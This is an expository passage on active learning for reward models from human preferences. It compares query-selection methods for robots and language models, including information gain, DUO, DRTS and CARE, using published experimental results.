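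Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal. If the learner shows a person the same manoeuvre twice, the person picks each copy half the time, whatever they want from the car. The expected volume removed is then 0.5, the highest possible value, even though the learner gains no information from the answer. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually ends at a different question.

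### What a hesitant answer is worth

Bıyık and colleagues use expected information gain instead, which subtracts the noise in a person's answer from the unpredictability of that answer. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the person gives the right one with probability p, then

information gain = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

| Chance of a right answer | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
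|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 bit |

A learner needs at least 18 answers that are right 60% of the time to get as much information as it would from one that is right 90% of the time. It needs even more if it keeps repeating the same question, because each new answer partly overlaps with the earlier ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge is right 90% of the time when the returns of the two behaviours differ by 2.2, and 60% of the time when they differ by 0.4.

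A learner can easily ask the less informative kind of question. To halve its list of candidates, it asks about the middle of the range it considers possible, where the two options may be close to each other. In Bıyık and colleagues' example, a household robot must learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 divides the range in half, but the person can't see the difference.

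The learner can divide the range at 5 metres per second by comparing 2 with 8 instead of 4.9 with 5.1. Suppose a person's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second between the robot's speed and their ideal speed. If their ideal is 7, they prefer 5.1 to 4.9 with probability 0.55, but prefer 8 to 2 with probability 0.98. Averaged over all ideal speeds from 0 to 10, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 provides 0.007 bits of information, while comparing 2 with 8 provides 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much.

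Wide questions stop helping once the learner has a good estimate. If it knows that the ideal speed is between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second, no pair of speeds provides more than about 0.06 bits of information, because people whose ideal is in that range have no strong preference between two speeds on either side of it. The answer also hardly matters by then, since a robot that moves at 5 metres per second is at most 0.5 metres per second away from the ideal.

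This suggests that the learner should stop asking at some point. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its cost. They prove that this rule never stops too early, because a question never becomes more informative, on average, after other questions have been answered. An agent that values labels one at a time by the reward they add can stop too early. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. In their simulations, they set the cost by trying it out on 100 simulated users.

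Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four simulated tasks tested. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to the information-gain questions than to the volume-removal questions, and slightly fewer than to random ones. Allowing users to answer "about equal" reduced the errors further.

They then recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. In each task, a participant answered 15 questions from each method in mixed order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. So informative questions can also be easy to answer. But the study with people compared the information-gain method only with volume removal,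 whose flaw was already known, and not with random selection.

### Short clips and neural networks

These methods need someone to choose a short list of features in advance. Christiano and colleagues instead trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict the reward from what the agent observes. They trained each network on a different random sample of the comparisons collected so far, then asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most.

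The judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They compared clips one to two seconds long, and could say that two clips were equally good or impossible to compare. In eight simulated robot tasks, each agent learned from 700 human comparisons, which take about 47 minutes at four seconds each. Across all the experiments, including those with video games, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience.

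Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher reward. In the robot tasks, a human comparison was generally 50% to 100% as useful as a simulated one. But human comparisons worked better for the four-legged Ant robot, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that stood upright. Experiments with a perfect simulated labeller can therefore overestimate or underestimate how useful people's answers are.

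Christiano and colleagues tested their query selection separately by replacing it with random selection. In some tasks, the agent did worse with selection by disagreement than with random selection. They call disagreement a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose queries by expected value of information, as Krueger and colleagues do for reward labels. Their experiments are the best-known success of human comparisons in control, but they are weak evidence for active learning. Much of the saving in labels came from the reward model, which can score millions of steps after training on a few hundred comparisons.

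In the model, judges also answer at random 10% of the time, however clear the choice is. Half of those random answers are right, so even the easiest question gets a wrong answer 5% of the time and can provide at most 0.71 bits of information.

In 2021 Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel presented PEBBLE, which many later methods build on. It reduces the number of labels needed in two ways that don't involve choosing questions. Before anyone answers a question, the agent explores without a reward, so the first clips show varied behaviour. Each time the reward model changes, the learner also recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience, so it can keep learning from old experience. With PEBBLE, a person taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used about 900. The two systems differ in too many ways to show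 how much of this reduction came from better questions.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel also proposed choosing pairs by entropy, which favours pairs where the predicted probability of each answer is close to one half. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, note that this method did about as well as ensemble disagreement in tests with a simulated judge, but argue that it places a heavy burden on real people. A perfect simulated judge compares returns of 100 and 100.1 as reliably as returns of 10 and 100, so tests with such a judge don't show how much harder close pairs are for people.

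### Simulated judges who make mistakes

To make such tests more realistic, Lee, Smith, Abbeel and Anca Dragan created B-Pref, also in 2021. This benchmark includes five kinds of simulated judge that depart from perfect answers:

- one errs more often when the returns are close, as in the Bradley-Terry model;
- one gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time;
- one skips the question if both clips are bad;
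- one calls the clips equal if their returns are close;
- one pays more attention to the end of a clip than to the beginning.

Random mistakes were especially harmful. Methods that did well with a perfect judge could do much worse when 10% of the answers were wrong. By the formula above, this error rate reduces the information in an evenly balanced question from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. The loss can be greater if the learner doesn't allow for mistakes, because it then adjusts the reward to fit the wrong answers.

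These judges reproduce some of the ways people differ from a perfect program, but each follows a fixed rule that doesn't account for tiredness or changes in preference.

### Asking about what the robot does now

Feng and colleagues' method, DUO, is based on the idea that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which comparisons to ask for. Once a robot has learned to walk, comparing two ways of falling over helps it little, even if the reward model's prediction of which is worse is very uncertain. DUO therefore selects pairs in three stages.

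The method first selects stored runs that the current policy might produce. For each run, it adds up log π(a|s) over all the steps, where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. It samples only runs with an above-average total, and samples those with higher totals more often. This lets it reuse an old run if the robot would still behave that way.

Next, three reward networks predict the judge's answer to each pair. DUO discards pairs for which all three predict the same winner and ranks the others by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. The gap is 0.8 for predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but only 0.02 for predictions of 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51. Entropy would rank both pairs equally, but in the second case all three networks predict that the clips are about equally good, and a person would probably find them hard to compare.

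Finally, DUO removes near-duplicate pairs. It calculates how the predicted rewards of the two clips in each pair differ at each step, groups pairs with similar differences, and selects only one pair from each group for people to compare.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three simulated walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with budgets from 200 to 10,000 comparisons. It outperformed PEBBLE and four of its successors in most tasks. In a running task it did slightly worse than QPA, a method that also favours recent behaviour. In a door-opening task all the methods reached a similar success rate, but DUO used only about 2,760 comparisons, while the others used almost their whole budget. Removing any one of DUO's three stages made the results worse.

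Part of DUO's advantage came from timing. Because it removes near-duplicates, DUO asks fewer questions per round and spreads its questions over a longer part of the training. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' questions similarly in a four-legged walking task, all of those methods improved, although DUO remained ahead. A designer can therefore get some of the benefit by saving questions for later, without estimating uncertainty.

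DUO also did well with B-Pref's imperfect judges. In the four-legged task, it beat almost all the other methods with every kind of judge except the one that makes random mistakes, where it did slightly worse than QPA. These results compare DUO with rival methods, so they don't show how many labels it saves compared with random selection.

Only one real person was tested as a judge. This person already knew the task and wanted a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. They answered 150 questions from each of the two methods, DUO and PEBBLE. After training, the DUO robot succeeded in all ten tests, while the PEBBLE robot hardly stood up. The difference is large, but a trial with one judge can't show how often other people would get the same result.

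### Sixty questions in each of twelve tasks

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares active and random selection for five learning methods. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, is meant to use expected information gain with neural networks, which is difficult because it requires a posterior over thousands of parameters. PreferenceEKF describes the network's possible variations with only 200 numbers. It updates them after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements.

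The 12 tasks included walking robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. In each task, the learner started with eight labelled pairs and chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000. A simulated judge answered roughly 5 to 15% of the questions wrongly. Zhou and Biyik measured how well each learner predicted the judge's answers to 3,000 other pairs, averaged over the course of learning. The table shows how much this score rose when the learner chose questions by information gain instead of at random.

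| How the learner represents its uncertainty | Gain over random selection | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | Yes |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the best network) | 0.04 | Yes |
| Sampling only the network's last layer | 0.03 | Yes |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | No |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) | −0.02 | No |

The learning method often mattered more than the choice of questions. When all the methods chose their own questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation and 0.25 higher than dropout. By these figures, PreferenceEKF with random questions would still score about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with questions it chose itself. If a study tests active selection with only one learning method, the reduction in labels it reports may be specific to that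 method.

PreferenceEKF did better than random selection overall when its acquisition function was information gain, but not when it chose questions by disagreement or entropy. With disagreement, it did much worse in two tasks, one with the pen and one with a large maze. These results also come from simulated labels.

Zhou and Biyik then repeated the experiment with comparisons crowdsourced from people. None of the methods predicted these answers well, and active selection did not beat random selection for any of them. They think the likely reason is that the judges had different preferences, while all the methods were modelling a single judge. For example, if some people want a robot to walk fast and others want it to walk smoothly, they will give contradictory answers when one walk is faster and the other is smoother. Careless answers could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't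 distinguish between these explanations.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to deal with unreliable trainers. The agent already receives a reward from its environment and queries a crowd only on the actions it is most uncertain about. The method accounts for differences in trainers' skill and the possibility that some may give wrong answers on purpose. This should help with careless trainers, but a learner that measures reliability by agreement could also treat an unusual preference as carelessness.

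Better predictions of the judge's answers did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods, including asking questions at random, produced policies of similar quality. These policies were about as good as those trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. They learned from recorded behaviour, and Zhou and Biyik point out that such training can largely ignore the reward if the recordings show only experts. The test may therefore have been too easy to reveal a difference.

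### Effort, waiting and fatigue

A question takes more of a person's time if they have to wait while the learner chooses it. Suppose a judge needs four seconds to answer each question, and the learner needs ten seconds to choose each pair. Random pairs can be prepared in advance, so each takes four seconds of the judge's time, while each chosen pair takes 14. Active selection then saves time only if it needs fewer than 29% as many questions as random selection. If the learner instead spends ten seconds choosing a batch of ten pairs, each question takes five seconds on average, and active selection saves time if it needs fewer than 80% as many.

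When questions are chosen in batches, the ten highest-scoring ones may all be about the same thing. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) addresses this by choosing questions that are informative and different from each other. In simulated driving, these batches clearly outperformed random questions, many of which were redundant. They also clearly outperformed questions chosen one at a time, which took too long to compute. Ten people then answered 150 questions for each of two tasks, in batches of ten. This shows that people can work with such a system, but the comparison with random selection used simulated answers.

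An earlier version of the work, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), found that 70 answers were enough for a simulated car to drive safely and sensibly. People largely agreed on how the car should drive, although two seemed to prefer a more aggressive style. In a task where a robot tosses an object into a basket, their preferences fell into four groups. Averaging everyone's answers would therefore cause fewer problems for driving than for tossing.

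Methods that learn about equally well can also differ greatly in computing time. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes of computation with active selection, while sampling the last layer took 13 hours and reached almost the same accuracy. The slower method would be impractical when a person has to wait for each question.

Fatigue makes long sessions less efficient. If a judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% during a session, the information in each evenly balanced answer falls from 0.53 to 0.28 bits, so the learner needs almost twice as many answers for the same information. A study with 30 questions per task, such as the one by Bıyık and colleagues, is probably too short to reveal such a decline. It also recorded how easy people found the questions, which doesn't measure how long they took to answer or how often they would have changed their minds.

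*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists uncertainty, variety, ease of answering and waiting time among the criteria for a good question. It finds that choosing questions by uncertainty scores often seems to work better than choosing them at random. This matches the average result in simulations but not the result with Zhou and Biyik's crowdsourced labels.

A question may also be easier to answer if it is asked when the answer matters. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a simulated car asks the person questions during the drive, such as whether they would rather slow down or overtake. With simulated drivers, the method needed fewer questions on average than either of the two methods it was compared with, and the car drove better. The researchers repeated the experiment with people and asked them whether the car's questions came at important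 decision points and offered reasonable options.

A learner can also ask fewer questions by getting more information from each answer. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the learner follows up a comparison by asking which feature mattered most to the person's choice. With four features, this second answer can provide up to two bits of information, while the comparison can provide at most one. In a laboratory study of driving styles, people preferred the car that had learned from both kinds of question to one that had learned from comparisons alone. They also reported a better experience of training it, even though they had to answer an extra question in each round.

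## Choosing which language-model outputs to label

A language model can write any number of responses to the same request, so a developer always has more responses than the labeling budget covers. Researchers can test methods for choosing which responses to label at a much larger scale than they can with robots, because collections of human comparisons already exist and another language model can replace the human judge.

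### From labels to training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which takes no labels from judges. They then use many preference labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. One method trains a reward model on these labels, then uses reinforcement learning to make responses with high predicted rewards more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without a reward model, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

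With verified answers, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns these rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the model always or never solves a problem, all the advantages for that problem are zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

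### Uncertainty that misses the errors

Selecting outputs by uncertainty works only if the reward model is uncertain where its predictions are wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Reducing the number of labels matters because 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

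Their learner could reveal 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000 comparisons people had already made. It repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. One version picked the comparison with the least predictable answer, and another picked the one on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. A third used Thompson sampling, which follows the predictions of one randomly chosen ensemble member. None did significantly better than random selection.

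To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate reward model on all the labels and used it as a simulated labeller, so they knew the true probability of every answer. They checked whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were furthest from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure explains only about 13% of the variation in the errors. Although the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated (when it gave a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time), its disagreement didn't reliably show which predictions were inaccurate.

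Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but only if the members stay close to it, which tends to make them share the same mistakes. The task also left little room for improvement. Even with all the training labels, a reward model of this size agreed with people on only 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

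Two years later, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, reported savings on the same kind of Reddit data. They blame part of the earlier failure on batches full of similar comparisons, a problem that also arises when robots ask several questions at once. Their method chooses the comparison with the highest value of

expected information gain + β × (entropy of the prompts chosen so far, including this one),

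where β sets the weight of the second term. The entropy is high when the prompts are spread widely across the language model's internal representation of text. The learner updates this term after every pick, even within a batch, so a second prompt on the same subject scores lower than the first.

With this method, a reward model needed 33% fewer labels on the Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles to predict people's choices as well as it did with random selection. Because the labels came from real people, this is stronger evidence for active learning than most of the robot experiments. However, the result covers only the reward model's predictions, and Zhou and Biyik found with robots that better predictions do not always lead to better behaviour.

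Gleave and Irving had also warned that a fixed pool may hide some of the benefit, because a learner that creates its own pairs might find more informative ones. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) let the learner pick two responses to compare from the 100 that Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote for each prompt. The best rule they tested was double Thompson sampling, which draws one of ten reward models at random and takes the response it scores highest, then draws again until it gets a different response to compare with the first. With about a tenth as many labels, this rule matched the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000 labels.

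A rule called infomax, which picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, performed best at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues think it kept refining estimates for responses that the evidence already suggested were poor. Their finished system generated 100 responses and returned the one with the highest predicted reward, so it mainly needed to distinguish between the best ones.

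This tenfold saving depends on a simulated judge, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. The judge agreed with people on about 75% of test comparisons. It followed the same Bradley-Terry formula that the learner assumed, and it also scored the finished system.

### Thirty models and nine ways to choose a pair

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules under the same conditions, and the two that had looked promising in 2024 did badly. The comparison used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Thirty language models from 12 families each wrote a response to every prompt. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the responses differed widely in quality.

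The learner then went through the prompts in batches of 64. An ensemble of 20 small neural networks predicted the reward of each response, and the spread of their predictions served as the measure of uncertainty. A selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and an AI judge, the language model Qwen 3 235B, scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average counted as preferred, and the learner retrained the ensemble on the results.

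Melikidze and colleagues measured the quality of each finished dataset by training two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on it. They fine-tuned one copy with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and chat. They turned the other copy into a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model picks the better response. The table shows the gains over the starting scores, which were 0.506 on the four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The quality gap is the difference between the AI judge's average scores for preferred and rejected responses.

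| Rule | How it picks two responses | Responses judged per prompt | Quality gap | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 2 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4 | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model, assumed to be better, and one from a small one | 0 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
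| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 2 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest choice for best response and its strongest rival | 2 | 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | The best response by one random draw of the rewards and the worst by another | 2 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 2 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

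Melikidze and colleagues devised two selection rules, DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) and DeltaUCB. After DPO, the model gained nearly three times as much with DRTS as with random selection. InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random selection on these prompts and on three other sets.

### Why clear pairs taught more than uncertain ones

The gains after DPO largely increase with the quality gap. The three rules with gaps of 0.5 or less gained about 0.02, the two with gaps of about 1 gained about 0.04, and the four with larger gaps gained more than 0.1. DTS and MaxMinLCB are good at finding excellent responses but pair them with other excellent responses. InfoMax mostly picked small, older models, whose quality varies unpredictably, so even its preferred responses averaged only 3.7 out of 5.

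DPO moves the model towards the preferred response and away from the other. If the two are almost equally good, they may differ mainly in length or phrasing, and the model learns little about quality. The label is also less reliable. If people followed the Bradley-Terry model on the judge's scale, they would agree on the better response 57% of the time at DTS's average score gap and 94% of the time at DRTS's.

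This reverses the usual logic of active learning, which avoids comparisons with predictable outcomes because they have almost no expected information gain. DPO trains directly on the two responses, so a good response paired with a bad one is a useful example even when it is obvious which is better.

It also explains why 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB trained a better model than 60,000 pairs chosen at random. Random pairs are often close in quality, and adding more of them doesn't make the contrast any clearer. DRTS and DeltaUCB need a pool of models whose responses differ in quality. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 in that test to 0.017. A pool of only the five largest and five smallest models still gave a gain of 0.090.

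The sixfold saving does not carry over to reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the score from the full original dataset. The reward model trained on InfoMax's pairs scored 0.019 above the one trained on randomly selected pairs, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. DRTS's advantage in reward modelling is also doubtful, because it averaged +0.277 over five repetitions with different random seeds, the same as the single run of random selection. After DPO, its average gain in those repetitions was +0.114, still far above random selection. The table may somewhat overstate how well the active rules perform, because the researchers tuned each rule's settings on the same benchmarks, while random selection had no settings to tune.

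The saving also depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random selection gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. Random selection achieved its gain only with the large dataset, so DRTS still saved labels. But a developer who already had 60,000 random pairs would have gained more by switching from DPO to SimPO than by collecting a new dataset with DRTS. With a third method, IPO, training on the InfoMax pairs badly damaged the model, whose score in school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero.

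### The rule that needs no judge

DeltaQwen used no labels and had the largest gain after DPO. It always treats the response from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than the one from a model with 0.6 billion, which is usually correct. Most of what the model learned from DPO in this experiment therefore seems to come from the contrast within each pair, and little from the judge. A fair account of the labels DRTS saves should include this baseline, since DRTS used two judged responses per prompt and did slightly worse.

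A reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs, however, gained only 0.100, far less than with random selection. When every pair comes from the same two models, the reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of judging the response. DeltaQwen also did worse than random selection with IPO and SimPO. Developers still need labels on varied responses if they need a reward model, or if they work in a specialist field where the larger model isn't reliably better.

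DRTS also benefits indirectly from earlier labels, because its ensemble is built on an existing reward model trained on preference data that others had collected. For a language or profession without such a reward model, its first choices of what to label would be much less well informed.

### The computing bill

Generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), judging them all took another 600, and running the selection took 32. The researchers judged every response in advance to compare the selection rules. In ordinary use, judging two responses per prompt would take about 40 GPU-hours.

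Random selection doesn't need the other 28 responses. It would take about 80 GPU-hours, 40 to write the pairs and 40 to judge them, compared with 672 for DRTS. If DRTS needs only a sixth of the prompts, its total falls to about 112, still more than random selection needs for the full set. With an AI judge, selection methods like DRTS therefore produce a better model but don't reduce the computation needed. They save money when people judge the responses at expert rates. Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing which models to prompt before generating any responses, which would remove most of the remaining cost.

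### When majority votes replace verified answers

In mathematics, a developer can use a model's own answers to label problems instead of paying for the correct ones. The model attempts a problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the label, called a pseudo-label. Training then rewards the attempts that match it.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that accuracy under majority-vote training first improves and then drops sharply. When the majority is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer, which makes it more common in the next round and produces more wrong majorities. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed only the problems where the majority was wrong, so these errors seem to be the main cause of the collapse.

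A developer who can afford some verified answers should therefore spend them where a wrong vote does the most damage. Wang and colleagues measure this with the corrective advantage gap. They calculate the advantage of every attempt twice, once with the verified answer and once with the vote, and take the distance between the two lists:

gap = √( Σ (true advantage − voted advantage)² ), summed over the attempts.

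In one of their examples, a model answered a problem eight times. Two attempts gave 3, which became the pseudo-label, and one gave 6, the correct answer. The vote gives the two wrong attempts an advantage of 1.73 each and all the others −0.58. The verified answer gives the one correct attempt 2.65 and all the others −0.38. The gap is 4.41. The same formula gives these values for other outcomes with eight attempts:

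| Outcome of the vote | Gap |
|---|---|
| The majority is right | 0 |
| The majority is wrong, and no attempt is right | 2.83 |
| Two attempts agree on a wrong answer, and one is right | 4.41 |
| Five attempts agree on a wrong answer, and three are right | 5.66 |

A label is most useful in the last case, where the vote rewards every wrong attempt and penalizes every right one. If no attempt is right, a label prevents harm but gives the model nothing to imitate. Wang and colleagues also prove that a larger gap lowers the limit on how well the voted update can agree with the correct one. In the simplest case, where all attempts affect the model's parameters equally and independently, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 − gap²/16 for eight attempts. For a gap of 4.41 the cosine is −0.22, so the voted update points slightly away from the correct one. For a gap of 5.66 it is −1,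 so the two updates point in opposite directions.

The learner can't calculate the gap without the verified answer, so the method, called CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers. They look at how the answers divide into groups, how long the attempts are, and the language model's internal activity. For each batch of problems, CARE follows these steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each vote is right. Keep the votes for the most reliable problems, usually a quarter of the batch, and scale their advantages by that probability.
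2. For the other problems, predict how many of the minority attempts are correct, which determines the expected gap.
3. Buy verified answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch.
4. Drop the remaining problems, train the language model, and use the new answers to improve both classifiers.

In a batch of 64 problems, the learner would keep the votes on about 16, buy answers to 12 or 13, and drop the other 35 or so.

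### How much of CARE's gain comes from selection

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested them on six other sets. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Training labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| Votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
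| 20% verified, chosen at random | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20% verified, most divided votes | 22.53 | 31.54 | 36.88 |
| 20% verified, largest true gap | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| 20% verified, CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All verified | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

With 20% of the labels, CARE brought the largest model to within one point of its score when trained with all of them. The 20% limit applies to each batch, and training went through the problems twice, so up to 40% of the problems could have received a label.

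Random selection did surprisingly badly here, no better than buying no labels, because the learner still trained on the votes for the other 80% of the problems, including all the wrong ones. CARE's eight-point lead over random selection therefore comes from both choosing good labels and dropping bad votes.

The learner that used the true gap helps to separate the effect of choosing labels from the effect of handling votes. It had perfect information about which labels to buy, which no real learner could have, but it kept all the other votes. On the largest model, it beat random selection by about four points. CARE beat it by another four, even though CARE had to predict the gap, so that further gain probably comes from how CARE handles the votes. On the smallest model, perfect selection gained nothing over random selection, so CARE's whole lead of 2.8 points seems to come from handling the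 votes better.

Wang and colleagues' other tests also point to both effects. The competing learners all improved when they trained only on their verified answers and ignored the votes, although CARE still did better than most of them. Replacing CARE's second classifier with a random choice among the doubtful problems made the results worse, so selection still matters after the bad votes are gone. Removing the reliable votes also made the results worse.

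On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the largest model solved 12% before training, 11% after training with random selection, 91% with CARE and 93% with all the labels. The random-selection baseline collapsed, so CARE's 80-point lead over it is a misleading measure of how well CARE picks its labels. Learning with the true gap reached 83% while keeping the other votes, so in this task a good choice of labels prevented most of the collapse.

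CARE took about 8% longer to train than random selection in a test where both learners ignored bad or unlabelled votes. Its weak point is that the researchers set the share of votes to keep by hand for each model and task. For the smallest model they kept only 10% in mathematics and none in the puzzles, because the first classifier was less accurate there. A developer with few verified answers would also have little data for choosing this share.

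### Checking a solution step by step

A model can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, so developers also train process reward models, which check each step of a solution. The labels for training these models are expensive because somebody has to find the first wrong step.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, reduced the number of labels by skipping solutions that the model judged confidently. An ensemble estimates the probability that each step is correct. The learner requests a label for the whole solution if, at any step up to the first suspected error, the average estimate lies between 5% and 95% or the members' estimates differ by more than a small threshold. Like Dasgupta's "mellow" learners, it doesn't search for the most useful solution to label.

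In a pool of 100,000 solutions, this learner needed only half the labels to match the score from the full set (0.673 on a standard test). Choosing the same number of labels at random gave a score 3.3% lower. With 62.5% of the labels, the learner scored slightly higher than with the full set, at 0.680. Using both the average estimate and the disagreement worked better than using either alone. Performance rose with ensemble size and levelled off at about 32 members, in line with Gleave and Irving's finding that larger ensembles give better uncertainty estimates.

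Duan and colleagues then applied the method to more than a million solutions and kept about 60% of them for labelling. The resulting model beat the previous best of its size by 0.7 points at an estimated fifth of the labelling cost. Because that larger saving also reflects differences in the data and in how each team produced its labels, the twofold saving in the smaller experiment is a better measure of how much selection saves.

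Selecting by uncertainty worked here but failed in two of the other recent comparisons. InfoMax did worse than random selection after DPO, and picking the problems with the most divided votes did about as well as random selection in Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests. One likely reason is that a solution step is either right or wrong, so labeling an uncertain step usually shows which it is, whereas a close comparison between two good chat responses may have no right answer.

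### What AI judges leave out

No person labelled anything specifically for the experiments with DRTS or step-by-step checking. Duan and colleagues used a language model, QwQ-32B, to look for the first mistake in each solution. This is a reasonable substitute for human labelling in mathematics, because a person could check the model's labels against the facts, but preferences can't be checked that way.

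The AI judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with people on 62.7% of the comparisons in one test. Melo and colleagues put agreement between human labellers at 60 to 75% for this kind of task, so the judge may be almost as good as a second person. But several people who err independently can outvote one another's mistakes, while the same program with the same settings will give the same wrong answer every time. If the judge is biased towards long or confident responses, its labels will have that bias whichever selection rule is used, and repeating the labels won't reveal it.

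The evaluation may favor the same kinds of responses, since a language model also judges the chat benchmark. DRTS gained 0.259 on that benchmark and random selection gained 0.077. On the other three, DRTS was still clearly ahead but by much less, with average gains of 0.083 and 0.036. The researchers also tried a judge that scored far higher on RewardBench 2 than the one they chose. Models trained on its labels were markedly worse in early tests, so a judge's benchmark score is a poor guide to how useful its labels will be.

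Experiments with an AI judge also can't show how selection rules would rank when the labels come from people who disagree with each other. In Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments, active selection lost its advantage when the labels came from a crowd. Rules like InfoMax might do even worse with people, because some of the uncertainty they target is human disagreement that no label can resolve. DRTS might do better, since people answer clear comparisons more reliably, as the noisy-answer calculation for robots suggests. But people might agree so readily on the pairs DRTS picks that a developer could use the ensemble's prediction instead of paying for labels.
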